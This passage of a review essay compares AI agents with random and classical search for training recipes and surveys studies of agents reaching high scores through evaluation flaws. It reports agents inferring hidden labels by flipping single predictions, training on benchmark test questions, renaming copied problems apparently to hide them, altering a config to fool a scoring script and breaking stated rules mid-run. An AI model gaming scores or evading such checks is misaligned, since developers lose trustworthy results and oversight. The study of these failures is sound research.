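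An average success rate doesn't show all of this risk. If there is an even chance that none of the agent's 20 hypotheses is right, q on the first run is still 1/40, which looks excellent. But half the time the agent never reaches the solution, no matter how often it goes through the list. Alternating directed runs with random ones protects against this, and takes at most about twice as many runs as the better method would alone. Yudkowsky argued more generally in a 2008 post, summarized in *[SEQ RERUN] Worse Than Random*, that if adding randomness improves a system, some part of it must have been doing worse than random, and that anyone who can identify that part can replace it with something better than randomness.

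Finally, the agent must be willing to use what it knows. It may notice a weakness in the scorer and leave it alone because of its instructions or training. But it has to hold back very consistently for this to make a difference. The agent in the table that acts on the right hypothesis one time in 100 is still 500 times as likely as the sweep to land in the region on each run. An agent that refuses every time has a q of zero for that region, lower than the sweep's, because a sweep can't recognize a flaw and avoid it.

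### Reaching a score sooner and reaching an edge solution

The p-to-q calculation supports the claim that directed search reaches high scores sooner. People often conflate this with the claim that the recipes it reaches are edge solutions, which the calculation doesn't support because it applies to any region, whether the recipes there are sound or absurd.

*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) compares changes to AI architectures with mutations in living things. The effects follow the same form of distribution in both, and the main difference is that the share of beneficial changes is higher for AI, at 13%. The paper's explanation is that directed search finds beneficial regions more efficiently but does not alter the landscape. If so, a sweep with unlimited runs would reach the same best recipe as an agent.

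Developers have a limited number of runs, so the speed of a search can change which recipe they end up with. Suppose sound recipes scoring 90 make up 1 in 100 draws, and edge recipes scoring 99 make up 1 in a million. A blind sweep of 500 runs will almost certainly return a sound recipe. An agent that looks for weaknesses in the scorer, and has a chance q of 1/20 of trying an edge recipe on each run, will probably find a 99 within a few dozen runs and keep it.

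Another agent might understand the scorer equally well but want a recipe for month-long training. It rules out recipes that would fail after the fifth minute and tests its favourites on longer runs. It may reach 90 in three runs without ever trying the edge region. Both agents beat the sweep, but the kind of recipe each returns depends on its goal and on whether the metric's highest scores lie at an extreme, as Yudkowsky expects.

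Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, separate speed from direction in a mathematical model. A population has to adapt after its environment changes, and at first only one individual in 10,000 behaves in the best way. Natural selection alone took about 145 generations to reduce the population's shortfall in growth to 1% of its starting value. This fell to 22 generations when the other individuals also learned, closing a tenth of their remaining gap to the best behavior in each generation and passing on the result. It fell to 6.2 when those individuals first generated a variant of themselves that closed a random part of the gap, up to half.

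The model assumes that every attempt moves towards the target, so its numbers illustrate how much a good sense of direction is worth but are not evidence that real agents have one. Its result for a wrong target is more informative. If the evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour, the searching individuals approach it at exactly the rate they would approach the right one. Generating more variants gets them there faster, and their scores from the evaluator keep improving. Selection on actual results eventually corrects the population, because the few individuals with the right behaviour grow faster, but this can be extremely slow when the wrong target is close to the right one.

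### Evolution without random mutation

Mutations in DNA are random, small and roughly reversible. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, replaces them with a directed tree of programs that design their own successors. Each program proposes its successors with fixed probabilities, which follow from its own code, and no lineage ever returns to an earlier program. Humans do not choose the designs. They control fitness, which is the amount of computing resources that a program's descendants receive. The population changes from one generation to the next by

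y(t + 1) = Q F y(t)

where y lists the quantity of each program, F multiplies each quantity by the program's fitness, and Q distributes the result among the successors it designs. The model leaves out communication between programs and any merging of their code. Programs also cannot adapt their way of designing successors to what other programs or humans do.

In this model, a program's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, not its own fitness. The lineage exponent is the long-run average factor by which the program's descendants multiply per generation. If two lineages start out equal and have exponents of 1.1 and 1.0, the first will outnumber the second by almost 14,000 to 1 after 100 generations. A mediocre program whose successors are good designers can therefore displace a better one. Fitness need not rise at all, and in Harris's example of a single chain of programs, each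 the sole successor of the last, it can sink towards zero.

Harris then adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which then only copies itself and keeps the same fitness. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest value that any lineage can reach. Without that limit, the guarantee fails, and programs with very low fitness can remain a large share of the population. Karpathy's keep-or-discard rule has an effect on recipes similar to η-locking, because the best one so far always survives.

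For the most troubling result, Harris assumes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the human evaluators, and that programs pass on the two traits independently. Under η-locking with limited fitness, both parts converge to their maximum. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgment. This could remove the pressure to deceive people, but programs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests.

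These theorems describe where a population ends up, not how long it takes to get there. A design counts as reachable whether a program proposes it every time or once in a million attempts, so convergence holds even when q is tiny. The programs do not need to understand the fitness function, since "directed" means only that design runs one way, from parent to successor. Harris's model supports the view that selection on a flawed score will eventually favour whatever the score rewards. How soon that happens depends on the proposal probabilities, which can differ by a factor of thousands between an agent that understands the scorer and a blind sweep.

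## Agents against random and classical search in measured comparisons

Published comparisons give several searchers a similar budget and compare their best scores. This shows how much an agent's knowledge helps it find good recipes, whether or not those are edge solutions, but it does not measure how often a searcher proposes a particular rare recipe. The benefit of that knowledge varies a lot with what the agent is allowed to change and how many runs it gets.

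### A fixed space of 14 hyperparameters

Ferreira and colleagues ran nine search methods on Karpathy's five-minute task. Each method got 24 hours of training time on one processor, and the team repeated every search with three random seeds. All the searches started from Karpathy's recipe, which scores about 0.991 bits per byte.

Four of the nine methods are classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, which uses a set of decision trees to predict scores from past runs. Another four depend on a language model. Two are versions of LLAMBO, which asks the language model to predict how candidates would score. The other two are a "confined" agent that can only set the 14 hyperparameters and an agent that edits the training code. The ninth method, Centaur, is a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model. The language model was Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, with its step-by-step thinking switched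 off, except where the table names Claude Opus 4.6.

| Search method | Best score (lower is better) | Trials that ran out of memory | Average step between trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, with Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% | 0.499 |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% | 0.413 |
| Code-editing agent, with Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% | – |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 36% | 0.369 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% | 0.580 |
| Code-editing agent | 0.9814 | 12% | – |
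| LLAMBO, original design | 0.9862 | 48% | 1.218 |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% | 1.382 |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 0.9882 | 61% | 1.130 |
| Confined agent | 0.9904 | 1% | 0.057 |

The confined agent came last, improving on the starting recipe by about 0.0006 in 24 hours, while random search gained 0.0037 and TPE 0.0142. About 286 of the agent's trials finished, compared with about 250 for random search, so it did not lack usable runs.

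The last column helps explain the result. Ferreira and colleagues rescaled each of the 13 numeric hyperparameters to run from 0 to 1 and measured the straight-line distance between consecutive successful trials:

step = √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δ₁₃²)

Two points drawn uniformly from this space are about 1.45 apart on average, so random search's 1.382 is close to the expected value. The confined agent's 0.057 is equivalent to moving one hyperparameter by 6% of its range, or all 13 by 1.6% each. The agent also stayed in a small region over the whole run. Its values for a typical hyperparameter had a standard deviation of 3.5% of the range, against 27% for random search. Since its best score was also nearly the same as the default's, the agent seems to have spent the day making small adjustments to Karpathy's recipe. TPE found better recipes in the same space by moving about seven times as far between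 trials as the agent did.

Memory failures mattered less than the 56% figure suggests, because crashes were so quick that random search lost under three of its 24 hours to them. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding crashes mattered more than searching widely. Their results only partly support this, since the confined agent almost never crashed and still came last, and SMAC beat CMA-ES despite crashing more than twice as often. A good searcher had to move away from the default without constantly trying recipes too big for the processor. Random search and LLAMBO moved away but kept trying recipes that were too big. The Optuna version of LLAMBO left failed trials out of the data given to the part that predicts scores, which may explain its crash rate, but the original design included them and still crashed in 48% of trials.

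Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, found a similar reliance on the default on eight small classification problems. The search covered four standard kinds of model and their settings. Their agent, which used Claude Haiku, reached 88.7% accuracy after one trial, against 83.7% for random search, but that first trial was a default recipe that the researchers had written into the program, and it ran before the program called the language model. When they gave random search the same default, the agent's lead was gone by the fifth trial, and by the twelfth the agent was 0.37 percentage points behind.

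On the *vehicle* data set, random search reached 82.4% accuracy on held-out data in 40 trials. The agent reached 73.3% in 12 trials, about the same as the default. Extending its search to 40 trials did not help, because the agent kept proposing reasonable-looking recipes close to where it had started. This data set accounts for nearly all the difference in held-out accuracy between the agent and classical search. On the other seven data sets, all the main methods and the untouched default gave similar results, so there was little room for any search to improve accuracy.

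### Choosing architectures and editing code

The same open model that failed as a confined agent did much better once it could edit the code, going from 0.9904 to 0.9814. Classical methods still found equally good recipes about four times as fast. The results of code editing also depended heavily on the model. The agent made no progress with a tiny version of Qwen, and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it crashed in about nine out of ten trials, mostly because it wrote broken code. With Opus 4.6, the agent reached 0.9770, practically level with TPE.

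Li (2026) makes much stronger claims for agents in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, which analyses 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. Two agents, using Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran for 27 days on a cluster of 16 H100 processors. They chose from 108,000 combinations of architecture, loss and training settings, each with further numeric settings. Models were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks collisions above harmless clips. After 50 trials, the agents had reached 0.985 and random search 0.965. Li also found that the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variance in scores, and concluded that the agents were doing more than tuning numeric settings.

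There are several reasons to discount the comparison:

- Li counted the agents' 50 trials from the repair of the last of four bugs. By then the system had completed about 7,500 experiments and built up a leaderboard that the agents could read. Random search started from nothing.
- The random-search arm had only 172 runs in total.
- An automatic program expanded the agents' three to five ideas per cycle into about 25 candidates by sweeping their settings, so the "agent" result includes some ordinary sweeping.

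The 94% figure means that good and bad architectures differed greatly, which would be true however they were chosen. The most important choice was V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, while the two weakest alternatives Li reports were trained on still images. V-JEPA 2 was one of six options, so a random search would try it about eight times in 50 trials, and all of the random search's best results used it. Preferring a video network for a video task is sensible general knowledge, but far from an edge solution.

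In a more informative control, Li shuffled the agents' own experiments and drew from them at random. The best of 50 draws averaged 0.988, slightly better than the agents had done in their original order. Any benefit from the agents therefore came from writing a good set of candidates, since their choice of what to run next added nothing measurable.

Ning and colleagues let specialist agents edit full training programs, with 1,197 trials across three public recipes:

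| Recipe | What the agents tried to improve | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Bits per byte, in ten minutes on eight processors and with a 16 MB size limit | 900 | 0.81% lower |
| NanoChat-D12 | CORE, a benchmark score for language models | 200 | 38.7% higher |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Time to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy | 97 | 4.59% shorter |

The starting points explain some of the difference in size. Parameter Golf began from a record-setting public recipe, while NanoChat began from an unmodified standard recipe that the team had run only once, as a baseline. The search kept only 45 of the 1,197 edits as improvements. By a strict count, 13% of the trials changed the architecture, which a sweep over a fixed set of hyperparameters could not have done.

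The team did not run a random search, so these gains show that agents can improve good recipes but not how much of the improvement required intelligence. The closest thing to a baseline is a set of controls on Parameter Golf with 200 trials each. Ten specialists lowered the score by 0.73%, ten identical agents by 0.60%, a single agent by 0.52%, and agents without a record of past trials by 0.33%. Even without that record, the agents' search was far from blind.

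### When only a few runs are affordable

Classical search methods learn from the scores of earlier trials, but some training runs are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave each searcher just five trials on each of 30 tasks built from recent research code. Each trial used about a tenth of the original training budget. The agents could read the logs but change only predefined settings. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting recipe, and 1 means matching the published result.

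Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407, random search −0.034 and TPE −0.113. Smaller models had little of this advantage, and the weakest, Gemma2-2B, scored very close to zero. So an agent can beat classical search in a purely numeric space if there are too few trials for the classical method to learn anything. Rodrigues and colleagues mention that TPE in Optuna draws its first ten trials at random by default. A version with that setting would never use its model in five trials.

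The scoring rule also favoured the agents, because Huai and colleagues scored the fifth trial instead of the best of the five. An agent can return to its best recipe for the last trial, while the last trial of a random search is just another random draw. In practice, a developer would keep the best run, so the true gap between agents and random search is probably smaller.

Runs take even more computation in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent system for this kind of training and tests it on a language model with four billion weights. The system reads the training curves, goes back to a saved checkpoint and continues with new settings. In a chemistry task, for example, it detected that the model was suddenly drifting from its starting behaviour and producing longer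 answers that were no better, so it made the penalty for drifting five times as strong.

LLMZero had 16 iterations per task, while random search and a grid search over the learning rate and one other setting had eight trials each. LLMZero stopped more than half of its runs early, which reduced the imbalance. It used between 4,159 and 10,013 processor-hours per task, and the classical searches used between 4,543 and 16,846.

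| Task | Random search | Grid search | LLMZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about biology papers | 37.6% | 39.0% | 42.6% |
| Science questions | 55.8% | 53.0% | 58.5% |

Across the four tasks, LLMZero's relative gain over grid search ranged from 6% to 15%. Each test had 500 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about two percentage points, so the 2.7-point lead over random search on science questions could be luck. A larger problem is that LLMZero could change its settings during training, while random and grid search could not. Part of its lead may come from being able to change settings at all, rather than from its diagnoses. No baseline made random changes at the same checkpoints, which would have separated the two effects.

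### Evolutionary search at equal token cost

In evolutionary search with a language model, the model edits the best programs found so far, an evaluator scores the results, and the search keeps the best. Researchers often justify this method by comparing it with independent sampling, in which the model writes each program afresh from the task description. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual comparison is unfair. An evolutionary proposal uses 16,000 to 39,000 tokens because its prompt includes the current program and some earlier ones, while a fresh sample uses 4,000 to 6,000. Giving both methods the same number of programs gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

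Researchers replayed 600 searches by the model GPT-5-mini, covering three evolutionary methods on five tasks in computer systems and geometry. With the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairs of method and task. In the other three, it won by 23% to 28%. All three involved the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. A good arrangement in this problem can be improved repeatedly, so past scores are useful.

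Independent sampling is not a blind sweep in this experiment, because both it and evolution use a language model that knows the task. The small gains from evolution therefore show that past scores added little to that knowledge, not that the knowledge was worthless. The result also depends on the model, since evolution won by an average of 30% on the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The budgets stopped where the supply of samples ran out, while evolution was still improving, so its measured gains are lower bounds.

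The largest correction came from rejecting incomplete solutions. On a task about scheduling 300 database transactions, one evolutionary method seemed to beat sampling by a factor of five, but its best program had scheduled only three of the transactions, and the scorer had accepted it. When Oved and colleagues reran the programs and required complete schedules, the advantage fell to 2%. By comparison, switching from equal proposals to equal tokens reduced the average gain over all 15 pairs only from 9% to 7%.

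Selection had spread this exploit. In the worst search, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates scored at its level. A search can find such a flaw by chance, but the program that exploits it then becomes the parent of later programs, which can inherit the exploit. Independent sampling would have to find the flaw by chance each time.

Only 3 of 120 searches on this task ended in an invalid program, but developers usually run several searches and keep the program with the highest score. At a rate of 2.5% per search, the chance that at least one of 40 searches ends in the exploit is about 64%, and developers would then keep the invalid program. The two geometry tasks had none of these problems because their scorers checked that the answers were valid.

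### Newer models

In May 2026, Ferreira and colleagues updated their spring comparison with more seeds and newer Claude models. With Opus 4.6 in place of Qwen, the confined agent averaged 0.9757 over five seeds, and with Opus 4.7 it averaged 0.9752. TPE averaged 0.9755, now over eight seeds. The earlier failure to move away from the default was therefore a weakness of a smaller model, or of running it without step-by-step thinking, and not of language models in general. The code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 also matched TPE, at 0.9753. These differences are within the noise, so the stronger agents performed as well as TPE, a classical method from 2011, but did not clearly beat it.

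By the autumn the best models were outperforming people at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, set eight new research problems, such as selecting training data and training language models, and gave each participant 40 hours on one H100 processor. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, and a second, fixed model wrote and ran the code. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who worked with the same coding model, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline. They measured

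compute multiplier = computing time the best expert needed / computing time the model needed

to reach the same score, taking the weaker of the two final scores as the target.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It attempted seven of the eight problems and refused the other. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. On a subset of four problems, Opus 4.5 had a multiplier of 0.14 and Opus 5.0 had 1.12, and the best models' multipliers had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

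The quality of the final results, ignoring how quickly the models reached them, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. Much of the recent progress has therefore been in reaching a given score sooner. The models also stayed close to known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used another model to classify 540 of the submitted solutions, and it found many new combinations of published techniques but no solution with a component new to the literature. The human experts produced none either. These results are at best weak support for the claim that directed search reaches strange new regions, although a familiar technique can still be an edge solution if the metric rewards it for the wrong reason.

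*TasteVal* did not test random search or TPE, so its results don't show by how much Opus 5.5 would beat them. Its results for older models give some indication. Models such as OpenAI's o1 often found one working solution and then only swept its hyperparameters, and an expert needed only about 7% of o1's computing time to match o1's final score. The gap is a rough measure of the computing time wasted by sweeping around a mediocre idea, though part of it comes from o1's poor first ideas.

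In one of two further experiments on where the advantage comes from, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and all validation scores on four of the problems. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experiment also removed both the description of the metric and the feedback from it, so it does not show which mattered more. The models built their own tests in response, and Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data looked like and found similar public data.

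In the other, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. The best predictions were about halfway in accuracy between the naive guess that the next score will equal the last one and the limit set by random variation between runs. Directed search depends on such predictions, so it still has considerable room for improvement. Some agents also accounted poorly for luck. The strongest human participants measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

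### Dividing the work

Centaur, which combines the classical optimizer CMA-ES with a language model, achieved the best result in the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues. CMA-ES proposes every recipe. On 30% of trials, the language model receives the proposal, the optimizer's internal state and the recent results, and may substitute its own recipe. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and full-length attention in every layer. The model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and switched to short-range attention, which saves memory. The new recipe was the best so far in that search.

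In the one search for which the team reported a breakdown, the model's own trials were no more productive than the rest, making up 32% of the trials and 25% of the improvements. Giving the model more control made the results worse, and the score worsened to 0.9902 when Qwen3.5-27B chose 80% of the recipes. In later results, Centaur with Opus 4.6 kept its lead over TPE with eight seeds (0.9738 against 0.9755), but the versions with Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse than TPE.

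*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) divided the work differently, with good results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote and tested up to 160 network architectures for a task. It then split the best one into slots and wrote alternative modules for each. A conventional evolutionary search explored combinations of these modules, using up to 160 more evaluations. The model's own best design beat the best published baseline on 10 of 17 tasks. The model's designs improved quickly and then stalled, and the evolutionary search often found better combinations of the parts. On the task with the largest gain, the error fell from 45.1% to 38.7%, but two tasks showed no improvement. The main results come from a single run per task.

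Knowledge helps most when the agent chooses the variables, as it did here, and when each run takes so many resources that a developer can do only a handful. When there are only a dozen numbers to tune and a run takes five minutes, TPE can learn from a few hundred scores most of what an agent would know in advance, and an agent that relies too heavily on its knowledge may never move away from the default settings.

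## High scores that agents reached through flaws in the evaluation

Agents have also raised scores in ways that do nothing for the developer's real goal. The comparisons so far mostly set this aside and treated a better score as a better recipe. These tricks required anywhere from no understanding of the scoring to a detailed one.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The AI company Anthropic has published an unusually full record of agents exploiting such flaws. It comes from an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model when the only available teacher is a less capable one. The weak model stands in for humans, and the strong model for future systems much smarter than the people who oversee them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6.

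The teacher had half a billion weights and the student four billion. They worked on three kinds of yes-or-no question: whether people prefer one chatbot answer to another, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and whether a program is correct. The teacher labels the training examples and gets many of them wrong, and the student has to learn without seeing the correct labels. The metric is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

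PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student with 64.6% accuracy has a PGR of 0.23, and one with 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

The real results on the chat questions were PGRs of 0.23 for two of the researchers and 0.97 for the nine agents. The researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods. The agents reached their score within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from the others, but could read the other agents' findings on a shared forum and copy their code. It could also send predictions as often as it liked to a server that held the correct labels and returned the PGR.

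The comparison with people favors the agents, because the researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had more hours to work. The 0.97 is also less reliable than a score on a held-out test because, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, unlimited submissions meant that the test questions served as a validation set.

### Nine copies of one searcher

Wen and colleagues either gave each of the nine agents a different, loosely worded research direction to start from or let all nine choose their own. They then had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods and measured how evenly the agents spread across them.

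Agents without an assigned direction soon converged on a few types of method, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Their scores rose more slowly and ended lower than those of agents with assigned directions. Copies of one model tend to propose similar ideas, so running nine of them widens the search less than ninefold. A random sweep doesn't have this problem, since its later draws are as varied as its earlier ones. Part of the agents' success therefore came from the people who wrote the list of directions. When Claude instead wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, the list leaned heavily towards self-training and the results were much worse.

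Agents given different starting points found methods that the researchers had not expected to work. One method reached a PGR of 0.75 by training the student on only half of the examples. It keeps examples whose labels fit the way the student already groups the data internally, such as when similar examples have the same label. It also favours examples for which the teacher's predictions are moderately uncertain. Wen and colleagues call this method alien, though they could still understand how it worked.

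Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, trains the student with gradient descent and then adjusts some of its weights with an evolution strategy. The strategy rewards confident answers that stay the same when the two chatbot replies swap places, so it needs no labels. The agent replaced part of the inner loop, which no sweep over hyperparameters could do. Both methods are unusual and score well without exploiting flaws in the evaluation, so they support the claim that directed search can find strange recipes, including sound ones.

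The researchers took two of the agents' methods from the chat questions to maths and code, changing only the hyperparameters. The best method worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on code, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker there. A method with a PGR of 0.78 gained half a point, which is within the noise, when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. They suspect that they drew out the larger model's own judgments poorly, but they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models at hand.

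### Four exploits that nobody planned

The agents also raised the PGR in four ways that had little or nothing to do with better weak-to-strong training. None of the researchers had predicted them.

| Exploit | What the agents did | What the trick requires | Could a blind sweep over recipes do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed picking | Trained with many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next generation | Only the scores | Yes, at least one round of it |
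| Dataset shortcuts | Chose the most common answer to each maths problem; grouped programs by the model that had written them | A model of how people put such data together | Only if someone had already made the shortcut an option |
| Inferring labels | Changed single predictions and watched the score | A model of how the server computes the score | No, because it never edits single predictions |
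| Running the code | Wrote tests for each program and ran them | An understanding of what the labels mean | No |

Seed picking selects for luck, as any sweep does. The agents also built each generation on the last winner, which turns the sweep into a simple evolutionary search. Neither step requires understanding why one seed did better than another.

The label trick reveals a correct answer by changing one prediction and checking how the PGR moves. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the ceiling is 20 percentage points above the teacher. If an agent changes only one prediction, from yes to no, accuracy moves by 0.1 percentage points and the PGR by 0.005. If the PGR goes up, the correct answer is no, and if it goes down, the correct answer is yes. Each extra submission therefore reveals one label with certainty. The agents used this to obtain the labels for the five questions they were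 least sure about.

A simple program could do the same without understanding anything, by flipping predictions at random and keeping each flip that improves the score. But it would have to search over predictions, whereas an ordinary sweep searches over recipes. The insight was that the server's replies revealed the labels, and a searcher who knows this has hardly any searching left to do.

Gradient descent can also partly exploit the dataset shortcuts. A student that reads one program at a time may learn to recognize the style of a model that usually makes mistakes, and Wen and colleagues had mixed programs from several models to reduce this problem. The maths shortcut, however, requires comparing all the solutions to the same problem to find the most common answer, and a student that judges each solution separately never makes that comparison.

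Running the code is a good way to check programs, but it bypasses the teacher and the student, so the resulting score doesn't measure whether a weak model can train a strong one. The maths and code questions were so open to such tricks that the researchers used only the chat questions for the main search. Seed picking and label inference would work on all three kinds of question, and Wen and colleagues don't estimate how much those two tricks added to the 0.97. The best method's success on maths and code suggests that at least some of the gain was real.

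The obvious defences did not work well. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new exploits. Limiting submissions suppressed the exploits only when the limit was extreme, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any limit loose enough for ordinary research, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same exploits again. They could do this because the label trick took only about five submissions for five labels.

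Testing on out-of-distribution data (data from a different source than the training examples) did not expose the shortcuts either. The researchers switched to problems from another competition for maths and to harder problems for code, but high-scoring methods that relied on the shortcuts still did well, presumably because the new problems came with solutions gathered in the same way. In either maths competition, for example, the most common answer is likely to be right. Wen and colleagues recommend testing an agent's ideas on entirely new data sets. Anthropic has since applied the approach to a different problem, having Claude train models to do better on benchmarks of alignment failures.

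### Ten hours to train an assistant

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the agents found exploits on their own in a set-up built to resist exploitation. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would follow explicit rules. The task was post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small raw model, one benchmark to improve it on, an internet connection and ten hours on one H100 processor. It had to find its own data and write the training code. The full test covered all 28 combinations of four models and seven benchmarks.

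The rules barred agents from training on the benchmark's test questions, changing the scoring code or submitting any model other than a trained version of the one supplied. A separate AI system checked the code from each run for violations. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, so they did not raise an agent's average.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the raw models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had turned into assistants. Much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since the raw models reached 18.1% without any training when the prompt contained a few worked examples. But agents sometimes beat the developers on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought one model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, where the developer's version scored 67%.

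| Agent | Average score | Rule-breaking found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 12 flags in 84 runs, 8 of them on a coding benchmark |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6% | None |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7% | Trained on function-calling test questions with three of the four models; once used a forbidden outside model to write data |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (high effort) | 17.8% | One substantive flag across its runs |
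| Kimi K2.5 | 10.3% | Flags on four benchmarks; once submitted a ready-made assistant |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 9.5% | Flags on two benchmarks |

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, and note that the best agent also broke the rules most often. The table supports this only weakly, because the second-best agent had no violations and two of the weakest had several. Opus 4.6 also had three runs of each combination, while Kimi and MiniMax had one. The AI judge can also miss violations or flag runs that had none.

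The violations required very different amounts of knowledge. GPT-5.1 Codex Max seems to have made its mistake unintentionally on the function-calling test, whose public data set has a part labelled "train" that actually contains the test questions. A blind sweep could make the same mistake if a developer included that data set among its options. With ten options, it would pick the leaked questions in about one run in ten, and those runs would probably score highest. MiniMax's violation required more knowledge. It loaded the 448 questions of a science benchmark and repeated them ten times, with a comment in the code saying that the aim was to overfit.

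Opus 4.6 used the most detailed knowledge of the scoring. In some runs it looked up which test questions the model it was training had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. In another run it copied problems from the benchmark and changed only the function names, by adding a suffix. Rank and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to hide the copying. A blind sweep could not take these steps, because each depends on reading individual results or anticipating what an inspector would look for.

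The judge was instructed to look only for forbidden data and forbidden models, so the number of flags leaves out some other exploits. For example, Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model than the one in the table, trained a model on text in one chat format and then discovered that the scoring script would use another. It changed the trained model's configuration file so that the script would mistake the model for a different type and apply the format the agent wanted. The agent disclosed this in its final message.

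An agent could break a rule that it had stated earlier in the same run. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. Around the seventh hour, after several failed attempts at training, it generated the data anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see. An agent's willingness to use an exploit, one of the factors in q, can therefore change during a single run.

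### Fast kernels that slow down in use

Better search does not inevitably raise the rate of exploitation. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built a system in which one agent repeatedly rewrites the code of another research agent. The system keeps a rewrite if the rewritten agent does better on data it cannot see. Over eight days, the system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites.

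Srikanth and colleagues then tested the original and rewritten agents on the new task of writing kernels, small programs that carry out a network's basic calculations on a graphics processor. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran by itself on a fixed test input. The researchers then placed the kernels in the training code of a language model and two kinds of image model. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster than the original in isolation but crashed or lost over half of that gain during real training.

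The original agent's rate was 55% (21 of 38 pairings of a kernel with a model). After the last accepted rewrite it was 32% (12 pairings), compared with 39% (15 pairings) for an agent that human engineers had developed over two years. If the pairings are independent, the drop from 21 to 12 is about twice its standard error, so chance could explain some of it.

This definition of reward hacking doesn't depend on intent. A programmer who tuned a kernel to the test input without thinking about other inputs could fail in the same way, and so could a blind sweep over a kernel's settings that kept the fastest result. The rates measure how often speed in the test failed to carry over to training, and they can't separate deliberate exploits from ordinary overfitting.

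The decline might come from an instruction that one of the rewrites added to every coding prompt, reminding the model that hidden data will decide the final score and telling it to prefer robust solutions. Srikanth and colleagues did not isolate which change mattered. They also report that a faulty scoring script failed every test case whenever one case failed, and that the system repaired the script instead of exploiting it. The repair also protected the agent's own score, which makes it weaker evidence of good behaviour.

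### A search that diagnosed its scorer

The clearest example of a system finding a scorer's weakness comes from a logic puzzle. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzle to AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolutionary search with a language model. Three doors hide $0, $100 and $110, and three guards know what is behind them. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about Door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions and then opens a door.

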